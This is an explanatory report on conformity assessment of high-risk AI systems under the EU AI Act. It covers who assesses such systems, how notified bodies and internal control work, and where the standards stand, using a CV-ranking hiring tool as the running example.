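# Conformity assessment of AI systems: documentation, bias review and the limits of self-assessment

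## What a conformity assessment is and which AI systems need one

A conformity assessment is a procedure for demonstrating that a product, service, system or process meets requirements set in advance. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and pacemakers have gone through such procedures for decades. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) extends the practice to AI. The first of its rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. Once the rules apply to a system, a company may not put it on the EU market until someone has assessed it against the Act's requirements.

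The value of an assessment depends partly on who carries it out. A software company might sell employers a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs and produces a shortlist. If the company checks its own tool against the requirements, that is a first-party assessment. If an employer checks the tool before buying it, that is a second-party assessment, and if an organisation independent of both checks it, that is a third-party assessment. The applicants have no part in any of these. The company knows the tool best but also gains most from a pass. The employer mainly wants to know whether the tool finds good staff, rather than whether it treats applicants fairly. An independent body has less at stake, but it usually works under a contract with the company whose product it judges. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that legal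 scholars have criticised the AI Act on this ground.

Under the Act, the software company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider must get the system assessed.

### The product-safety model behind the AI Act

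The European Commission, which drafted the Act, based it on the EU's system of product rules, the New Legislative Framework. Under this system, legislators set general requirements, for instance that a toy must not choke a child. Standards organisations then supply the technical detail, such as how small a part must be to count as a choking hazard. The maker of many products may assess alone whether they meet the requirements, but for riskier products it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the product complies, and affixes the CE mark. Public authorities mostly get involved after products are on sale, when market surveillance authorities check them and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

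The CE mark is the maker's own statement that a product meets EU requirements, though shoppers often take it for official approval. In many cases, nobody outside the company has examined the product before it goes on sale. The same will be true of most AI systems that carry the mark, because the AI Act leaves the assessment of most listed uses to the provider.

According to Jacobs and colleagues, the framework rests on two pieces of legislation from 2008. One sets up a single national accreditation body in each country to assess and monitor the private organisations that do third-party assessments. The other lists eight standard assessment procedures, lettered A to H, from which each product law takes the ones that suit its products. The Commission had a practical reason for fitting AI into this scheme, since AI was already used in products that had to pass such assessments. In a 2020 white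 paper, it set the aim of sparing the makers of these products a second assessment.

Conformity assessment suits some harms better than others. EU product law developed around physical hazards, which engineers can often measure, for example by using a gauge to check whether a toy part is too small. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and there is no settled way to measure whether a ranking of job applicants is fair.

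### What the provider has to show

Under the Act, a conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in one part of the law, Section 2 of Chapter III. Their substance lies in seven articles:

- Article 9 (risk management): the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks throughout the system's life.
- Article 10 (data): training, validation and testing data meet quality criteria, and the provider examines them for bias.
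- Article 11 (technical documentation): before the system goes on sale, the provider draws up a file that shows how it complies.
- Article 12 (record-keeping): the system automatically logs events while it runs.
- Article 13 (transparency): deployers get instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly.
- Article 14 (human oversight): people can monitor the system, disregard its output and stop it.
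- Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity): the system reaches an appropriate level of each and keeps to it.

The assessment also covers the provider's quality management system, which is the set of written policies and procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its systems. None of the seven articles sets a numerical pass mark. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so much depends on the standards and the assessor's judgement.

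### Which systems count as high-risk

Most AI systems need no conformity assessment. The Act bans a few practices, sets transparency duties for some other systems, and leaves most alone. The full requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk either through product law or because its use is on a list.

An AI system must meet two conditions to fall under the product route. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party assessment of the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) tightened the definition of a safety component in July 2026, because lawmakers thought the old one risked covering too many systems. Under the amended text, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's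 annotated *Article 6*, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not qualify. In a lift, an AI system that detects a passenger in the doorway would count, but one that shortens waiting times would not unless its failure could hurt somebody.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names, object to the condition about third-party assessment. It makes the AI's classification depend on an earlier judgement about the product, which legislators may have made without AI in mind. Adding AI can make a product more dangerous, but if the product needed no outside assessment before, the AI inside it does not become high-risk by this route. Their strongest example is custom-made medical software.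 A program that informs a diagnosis on which a patient's life depends can belong to the highest class of medical device. But if a manufacturer makes it to order for one patient and it is not an implant, EU device law does not require third-party assessment, so the AI in it is not classed as high-risk either. An accreditation body has an interest in more outside assessment, but this gap follows from the wording of Article 6.

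Jacobs and colleagues saw a partial remedy in the EU's machinery law, which requires outside assessment where a self-learning component performs a safety function. After their article went to press, a 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already covered vehicles and aircraft (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI requirements apply to Section B products only through each sector's own legislation, so the Commission must now write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

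Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, whether or not the system is part of a physical product. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) limits this exception to systems that do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

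The provider assesses for itself whether the exception applies, and therefore whether the system needs a conformity assessment. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to authorities on request.

The Commission was due to publish guidance on these rules by 2 February 2026. It released the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of the year as the target for a final version. The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but it expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading. Another firm, Arthur Cox, says that under this reading, human review of the output does not take a system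 out of the high-risk class. The firm adds that a provider cannot avoid the class by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless on their own, because the Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

### The CV-ranking tool

The European Commission's general overview, *AI Act*, names CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The Commission's draft guidance on employment describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit". The Commission classes this tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could push down candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

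Other tools from the same hiring process end up elsewhere:

| What the tool does | Commission's draft view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants' CVs | High-risk | Recruiters rely on the scores to draw up the shortlist |
| Runs background checks and gives applicants a risk score | High-risk | It profiles people, so no exception is available |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk | It affects who learns of the vacancy |
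| Files information from CVs in a searchable database | Exception applies | The task is limited and has no material effect on selection |
| Schedules interviews | Exception applies | The task is purely logistical |
| Recommends vacancies to a jobseeker who runs the tool | Outside Annex III | The jobseeker controls it, not the employer |

Whether a system is high-risk depends less on its technique than on its intended purpose, the use the provider specifies for it. Software that matches people to vacancies is high-risk when an employer uses it to choose among applicants, but Annex III does not cover it when an applicant uses it to choose among employers. Filing CVs in a database falls under an exception, but a tool that searches the same database against a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk. The legal definition of intended purpose includes the provider's advertising,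 sales material and technical documentation as well as the manual, so a provider cannot settle the classification through careful wording in the manual alone.

Profiling is probably a second reason why the CV-ranking tool could not use an exception. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Predicting from a CV how well someone would do a job looks very much like that.

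### When the duties start

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

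The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements in the member states. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards organisations missed both dates, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. If the original date had stood, providers would have had to demonstrate compliance with broadly worded requirements before anyone had published the detail, and in some countries there would have been no authority to answer their questions.

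The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit of a model was lawfully on sale before the relevant date, later units are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A CV-ranking tool that a company launches in November 2027 for private employers would therefore need no assessment until its provider significantly altered it. Software that changes every few weeks may not stay exempt for long.

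No provider has yet had to complete a conformity assessment under the Act's high-risk rules, and there is no record of how well such assessments work. Evidence has to come from comparable regimes, such as New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools.

### Comparable duties in other countries

Outside the EU, similar duties tend to be lighter and apply to different parties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems used in recruitment. Operators must manage risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight, but the act only encourages them to seek outside certification, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment applies to federal departments. A department that plans to automate an administrative decision answers a questionnaire that assigns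 the project one of four impact levels, then publishes the result and adopts safeguards that are stricter at higher levels. A 2024 Colorado law was to require deployers of high-risk systems, including employers, to carry out an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 so they could revise it.

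## Who carries out the assessment: the provider or an outside body

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does it alone, through a procedure called internal control. Notified bodies come in for some biometric systems and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider can find its route by working through three questions in order:

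1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that law, with the AI Act's requirements added. This holds even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
2. Is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? If so, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.
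3. Does the system have a use listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III? If so, the provider must use internal control.

### Hiring, credit and the other listed uses

Points 2 to 8 cover every listed area except biometrics, including credit, which falls under essential services. Under paragraph 2 of *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers of these systems "shall follow" internal control. The company behind the CV-ranking tool may pay a consultant to check its work, but it cannot hand the assessment to a notified body.

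Recital 125 of the Act gives the reasons for this choice: certifiers had experience with product safety, but these systems pose a different kind of risk, so outside assessment should stay limited, at least at first.

The Commission can change the arrangement without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it move any of these uses, wholly or partly, to the notified-body procedure, and the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Before it does so, the Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced harm, and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work. It has no evidence yet on how well internal control works, because no provider has had to complete an assessment.

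### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

Some providers of listed systems will do no conformity assessment because they conclude that an exception in Article 6(3) applies, as with the software that files CVs in a searchable database. Nobody outside the company approves this decision in advance.

The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, kept the provider's duties to document its reasoning and register the system, but shortened the database entry. The provider no longer has to submit a short summary of its grounds for treating the system as not high-risk (formerly point 7) or a list of the member states where the system is available (formerly point 9). It must still give its own name, the system's name, status and intended purpose, and the Article 6(3) condition on which it relies.

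A jobseeker who looks up the CV database will therefore learn that its provider considers it to perform a narrow procedural task, but not why. The company keeps the full reasoning, and only authorities can demand it. In the recitals, the legislators called registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and described the shorter entry as more proportionate. The shorter entry saves providers a little work, but it omits the summary of grounds, which would have let outsiders spot a weak argument and alert an authority.

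An authority that doubts a classification can examine the system under Article 80 of the Act. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the requirements, the provider faces a fine. But the authority first has to identify the doubtful cases, and it now has less information for doing so unless it requests the file.

### When a biometric system needs a notified body

Point 1 of Annex III covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or infer their emotions. These are the only uses listed in the annex for which the Act can require a notified body, and whether it does depends on standards.

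A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. A provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself where suitable standards are missing.

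A biometric provider must use a notified body in any of these cases:

- There are no harmonised standards and no common specifications.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. In this case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

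This makes some sense, because a company that measures its system against a detailed standard has less room to judge it too favourably than one that decides alone what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. By October 2026 only the quality management standard had been published, so no biometric provider could yet have fully applied standards for all the requirements. Outside assessment would therefore have been the normal route had the rules been in force.

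That may change once the missing standards are published. If a provider follows them in full, it will be able to assess its own face-recognition system, and no other use in Annex III will require it to involve a notified body either. The remaining protection will depend on how demanding the standards are.

A provider that needs or prefers a notified body can normally choose any that is designated for its type of system. However, if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. This removes the commercial relationship between assessor and provider, but the authority must later judge whether its own approval was sound.

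### What a notified body does under Annex VII

Annex VII sets out the notified-body procedure. The provider applies with its technical documentation and the papers on its quality management system. The notified body then does the following:

1. **It audits the quality management system.** The body checks whether the provider's procedures for design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale meet Article 17 of the Act. It gives the provider a reasoned decision, and the provider must report any later change it plans to make to the approved system.
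2. **It examines the technical documentation.** Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection.
3. **It asks for more evidence or tests.** If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself.
4. **It looks inside the model if nothing else will do.** The body can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking.
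5. **It issues or refuses a certificate.** If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before it can apply again.
6. **It keeps the provider under surveillance.** The body carries out periodic audits to see whether the provider still follows its approved procedures, and it may test certified systems again.

Suppose a company reports a single error rate for its face-identification system, averaged over everyone in the test set. The notified body can ask for separate rates by age and ethnic group, and can measure them itself if it finds the answer unconvincing. Under internal control, nobody outside the company could insist on separate rates.

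The procedure still starts from the provider's account of its own system. The body reads the file first, runs its own tests if the provider's fall short, and examines the model itself last. An assessor who misses a gap in the file may never get to the later stages.

Jacobs and colleagues judge Annex VII by whether the assessor examines the organisation as well as the product, and whether someone keeps monitoring the system after it goes into use. They consider both criteria essential for AI because a single inspection can establish little about a system that goes on learning, or whose behaviour even its developers cannot fully predict. An assessor also needs to know how the company will detect and respond to problems, and it takes time to see whether the company follows its written procedures. In their view, Annex VII largely meets both criteria. Internal control meets them only in part,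 since it includes a check of the quality management system but no equivalent of the notified body's periodic audits.

### AI in regulated products

If AI is part of a lift, a toy or a medical device, the manufacturer counts as the provider and follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. A company that makes software for reading X-rays can therefore have the same notified body check both the medical and the AI requirements. This spares it a second assessment, but the product rather than the AI determines which procedure applies.

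Jacobs and colleagues matched the procedures in all these laws to the products they cover. Each of the eight standard procedures, A to H, appears in at least one law. The one that most resembles Annex VII is a variant called H1, in which a notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system and also examines the design. H1 is rare and appears mainly in the laws on lifts and cableways. In a more common combination, B with C, a notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it. This combination does not require an audit of the quality management system.

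Checking one specimen before sale may be enough for a gas valve, because the thousandth valve should behave like the first. The authors worry about software that changes in use. For instance, a system can become more biased over time if its outputs feed into the data it learns from, and a check before sale would miss this.

Article 43(3), which determines how much of Annex VII applies on top of the product procedure, changed during 2026. The original text added an examination of the technical documentation, including access to data and models and testing, but no audit of the quality management system. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added the audit and dropped the rest. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would replace one gap with another. Under procedure H, for example, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality assurance, so it could have approved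 an AI system without testing it. They argued that both the audit and the examination should be mandatory.

The adopted text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires both:

| Version of Article 43(3) | Audit of the quality management system | Examination of the file, with access and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Only if the product law requires it | Yes |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | Yes | Only if the product law requires it |
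| Adopted amendment, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The amended paragraph also adds point 5 of Annex VII, which covers periodic surveillance. On paper, AI in a product that goes to a notified body will now be subject to most of Annex VII, whichever procedure the product law prescribes. Manufacturers can build the AI procedures into their existing quality management system for the product.

### Products that avoid an outside assessment

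The stricter text helps only where a notified body is involved, and some product laws let a manufacturer do without one if it applies harmonised standards. For example, the maker of a ride-on toy with an AI system that brakes before an obstacle can assess the toy alone if harmonised standards cover its safety. Otherwise, the maker needs a notified body.

AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. Read literally, this rule would exclude the toy, because its maker can avoid such an assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the rule still covers the toy. Article 43(3) lets makers of high-risk systems use the standards option only if they also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. That condition would be pointless if products with such an option could never contain high-risk AI.

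The amended text supports them, since it says that a manufacturer need not choose third-party assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. This implies that a product can contain such AI and still qualify for self-assessment. The braking system would therefore have to meet the AI Act's requirements, but its maker could confirm this itself once the necessary standards exist. The paragraph does not explain how the notified body's audit and tests would work when no notified body is involved.

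The problem is worse for custom-made medical devices, most of which fall outside the high-risk class altogether. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this, and they call for an urgent correction. The 2026 amendment did not make one, and one of its changes to Article 6 also excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

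The product route may shrink further. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives at least equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act requirements can be limited. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in September that a reform of the device laws could remove medical devices from the Act's direct scope entirely (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). It has also criticised the European Parliament's health committee, saying that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association's members earn money from such checks, but the change would affect the product group where AI errors can do the most direct physical harm.

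### The AI Office's part in some assessments

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Since the 2026 amendment, it has also been the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. Under Article 75(1e), it is responsible for assessing these systems before they go on sale if they are high-risk and Article 43 requires a third-party assessment.

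Few systems are likely to meet all these conditions. The rule on companies that use their own models does not cover AI in regulated products, and biometrics is the only listed area in which Article 43 can require an outside assessor. A typical case would be a model developer that sells an emotion-recognition system based on its own model and has not fully applied the standards. If the same developer sold a CV-ranking tool based on that model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would carry out the assessment itself.

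According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, rather than have the AI Office do it. The Commission can withdraw the task at once from a body that performs badly. A provider that applies to the Commission cannot shop around for a lenient assessor, which reduces the conflict of interest in third-party assessment but does not remove it, because the provider still pays the body directly.

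### Who can act as a notified body, and how many there are

An organisation that wants to become a notified body usually first seeks accreditation from the national accreditation body, which confirms the organisation's competence and impartiality. It then applies to its country's notifying authority, which examines the application, designates the organisation and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Accreditation is the preferred evidence of competence, but only designation authorises a body to assess systems under the Act.

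The European association of accreditation bodies has recommended judging assessors under Annex VII by EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. It chose this over the standard for auditors of management systems because Annex VII also involves an examination of the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues find this choice sound. They also consider the standards for assessors under the product laws largely adequate for AI. They have few complaints about the competence required of assessors, but they criticise the procedures assessors have to follow.

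A body is designated only for certain types of system. The 2026 amendment introduced a list of codes to specify these types, in three groups: product laws, the three kinds of biometric system, and the underlying technology. To assess software that reads emotions from video, a body would need the code for emotion recognition and could add the code for systems that process images and video. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

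To increase the number of assessors, the amendment lets an organisation apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for a joint procedure. It also gives existing notified bodies for products a temporary power to assess high-risk AI, provided that their earlier designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. According to the recitals in the European Union's amending regulation, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The AI duties for products start on 2 August 2028. A body could still be waiting for designation on that date, because the amended article sets no deadline for the authority to decide on applications.

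It is unclear how many bodies member states had designated under the Act by late 2026, although the Commission must publish a list and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 35*). The process appears to be at an early stage. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it had become the first organisation accredited for biometric AI under the Act, with approval from the Dutch accreditation council for all three kinds of system. DEKRA described itself as authorised to carry out conformity assessments, but accreditation alone does not confer that power.

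Germany, home to several large testing companies, was still completing its legal framework in the summer of 2026. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026), a July statement, welcomed the upper house's clearance of the German implementing law and called for the quick creation of effective procedures for designating notified bodies. The association's members would be natural candidates for designation, so they have a commercial reason to want speed. But EU legislators had also given slow progress on national assessment arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

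A shortage of notified bodies would also matter for hiring and credit systems, though their providers don't need one today. The Commission must consider the bodies' capacity before it can require outside assessment for these systems, so a shortage would be a reason to keep self-assessment.

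## The provider's own assessment, step by step

Annex VI of the AI Act briefly sets out the internal control procedure, which has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that the development process and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

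Once satisfied, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, registers the system in an EU database and keeps the documents for ten years. From December 2027, the company behind the CV-ranking tool will have to do all this before it puts a new tool on the market.

Annex VI does not specify who should carry out the checks, so the engineers who built the tool may also assess it. It also does not require a report, so an authority that inspects the company later will find documents about the tool and the company's procedures, but perhaps nothing about how thoroughly anyone checked them.

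### Checking the quality management system

The company starts with its own written policies, procedures and instructions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, has a list of thirteen aspects that these must cover, lettered (a) to (m). For the CV-ranking tool, they could lead to entries like these:

| Points | What the provider must cover | Possible entry for the CV-ranking tool |
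|---|---|---|
| (a), (e) | A compliance strategy, and the standards to apply or other means where standards fall short | A decision to follow the quality management standard, plus the company's own method for judging accuracy |
| (b), (c), (d) | Design, development, quality control and testing, including how often tests take place | A rule that no new version goes out until someone has tested its rankings |
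| (f) | Data management, from collection and labelling to retention | A record of which employers supplied past hiring decisions |
| (g), (h), (i) | Risk management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents | A procedure for complaints that the tool ranks older applicants too low |
| (j), (k) | Communication with authorities, customers and others, and record-keeping | A contact person for the market surveillance authority and an archive of test reports |
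| (l), (m) | Resources, including security of supply, and the responsibilities of management and staff | A plan for the loss of a key software supplier, and a manager with the power to stop a release |

The article lists the topics but sets no minimum for any of them. Under point (d), for instance, the company must specify how often it tests the tool, but it chooses the interval itself.

The company's documentation must be proportionate to its size. The 2026 amendment added that this applies in particular to small and medium-sized businesses, start-ups and small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the small-business category). A start-up with five employees could describe its testing in two pages, while a large company needs a manual. The start-up must still meet the degree of rigour and the level of protection that compliance requires.

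A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system fulfils most of Article 17 of the AI Act by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. It must still set up the risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting that the Act prescribes.

Annex VI requires the provider to verify that the "established" quality management system complies. A strict assessor would examine the system as staff use it, for example by picking three recent versions of the tool and looking for the test reports that the company's own rules require, while a lenient one could read only the manual. Either way, the step need not produce a new document. The company itself keeps the quality management documentation, and national authorities can ask to see it.

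### How EN 18286 makes Article 17 checkable

A technical standard can supply some of the detail that Article 17 lacks. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted one, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as giving providers in any sector requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system.

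According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the October 2025 draft standard translates Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit, covering governance, documentation, the system's life cycle and evidence. Mandatory clauses use the word "shall", and Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to the provisions of the Act.

Testing intervals illustrate the difference this could make. The Act only requires the company to specify how often it tests. A checkable control could require it to set the interval in advance, name the person responsible and keep every result. A reviewer could then compare the number of results with the number of tests due. This would show whether the tests took place, but not whether the CV-ranking tool did well in them.

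In CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286*, "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers, rather than the everyday sense of customer satisfaction. Employers might be pleased with a tool that fills vacancies quickly, but that would not make up for a breach of the Act.

Some providers already follow ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard for AI management systems, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ too much from the Act's. ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not demonstrate compliance with Article 17, although a certified company may have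 done much of the work needed, since the standard also calls for an assessment of effects on people.

The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains how to implement each element of Article 17. It may help a small company get started, but it does not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

### Examining the file and comparing it with practice

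Next, the company checks whether the technical documentation shows that the tool meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Annex VI does not require new tests at this point. The developers should already have run the tests and put the results in the documentation, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on what they chose to measure.

Suppose that, according to the file, eight of the tool's top ten candidates were people experienced recruiters would also have picked. The assessor has to decide whether eight out of ten is an "appropriate" level of accuracy for a tool that affects people's chances of a job, and whether agreement with recruiters is a good measure of accuracy. The company would be wise to write down its reasons, because there is no notified body to challenge it on either point.

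In the last step, the company has to compare the documentation with how it actually designed and developed the tool, and with its plan for monitoring the tool after sale. For example, the assessor can check a claim that developers removed names and photographs from the training data by looking at the data, and a claim that they tested every version for bias by going through the version history. If done properly, this is probably the most informative part of the procedure, because it can reveal that somebody wrote the documentation afterwards to satisfy the law.

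If there is a mismatch, the company has to correct the file, the tool or its working methods before it can sign anything. A failed self-assessment may leave no trace outside the company's own records, whereas a notified body that refuses a certificate at least knows that the system failed.

### Declaration, CE mark and registration

*Obligations on providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the remaining formalities: a declaration under Article 47, the CE mark under Article 48 and registration under Article 49.

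Annex V of the Act requires the declaration to identify the system and the provider, state that the system conforms to the Act, and list any harmonised standards the provider used. If the system processes personal data, as a CV-ranking tool does, the provider must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. The person who signs the declaration must give their name and function.

For software, the provider can use a digital CE mark, as long as people can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. An employer who sees the mark without a number on the CV-ranking tool can conclude that the provider assessed the tool without a notified body.

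The provider then registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry for a high-risk system is much fuller than the entry for a system that falls under an exception. It includes the intended purpose, a brief description of the data the system uses and how it works, the member states where it is available, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. The entry is public for most listed uses. Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure in national registers.

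Different people can therefore see different parts of the record:

| Record | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|
| Database entry, declaration and instructions for the CV-ranking tool | Anyone |
| Technical documentation | National authorities on request, and bodies that protect fundamental rights if they need it for their work |
| Quality management documentation | The same authorities and bodies |
| Training, validation and test data | Market surveillance authorities, where their task requires it |
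| Source code | Market surveillance authorities, on a reasoned request and only if other checks are not enough |

So a rejected applicant can read the company's claim that the tool complies, but not the evidence for it. The employer is in much the same position unless it negotiates better access in its contract.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the declaration, the technical documentation and the quality management documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Member states determine how authorities can still get the documents if the provider goes bankrupt before then.

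### What the presumption of conformity covers

A provider that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Spanish guideline can give. The presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to show where it falls short. A provider that uses its own method has to justify that method itself.

The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, so publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. EN 18286 existed from July 2026 but gave no presumption until 14 October, when it became applicable through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The presumption also extends only as far as the cited text does. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the mandate to the standards organisations, refers to "harmonised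 standards or parts thereof" and to the requirements that those parts cover. A provider that skips a chapter gets no presumption for the requirements that chapter covers.

EN 18286 reportedly gives a presumption of conformity only for Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. The company behind the CV-ranking tool could follow the standard fully and still have no presumption that its training data are good enough or its rankings accurate. If an authority found that the tool marked down applicants with foreign degrees without good reason, the company could not defend the tool by citing its quality management system.

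In its request, the Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system. Article 17 is a duty of the company, so it is slightly unclear whether the presumption covers it. CMS nevertheless expected the standard to bring a presumption for everything mapped in its annex ZA, and the Commission has since cited the standard. A provider with a lot at stake may want legal advice on this point before relying on the standard alone.

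Under internal control, the provider decides for itself whether it has followed the standard. An authority can start by checking that claim, and if the provider has not done what the standard requires, the presumption of conformity no longer applies. Article 82 of the Act lets authorities demand action even on a system that meets all the requirements, if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

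### Where the other standards stand

Three other CEN-CENELEC standards are now formal drafts. *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to the national standards bodies for comment in May. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part deals with logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, have draft Slovenian editions dated 1 July.

| Subject | Main article | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
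| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Draft |
| Datasets | 10 | Not yet published as a standard |
| Bias | 10 | Not yet published as a standard |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Not yet published as a standard |

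EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards may take. Its draft came out for consultation on 30 October 2025, and the Commission cited the final text eleven and a half months later. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready for use in the spring of 2027, about seven months before the duties begin. That is a tight schedule for a company that has to change how it develops software. The standards on datasets and bias, which matter most to job applicants, could come even later.

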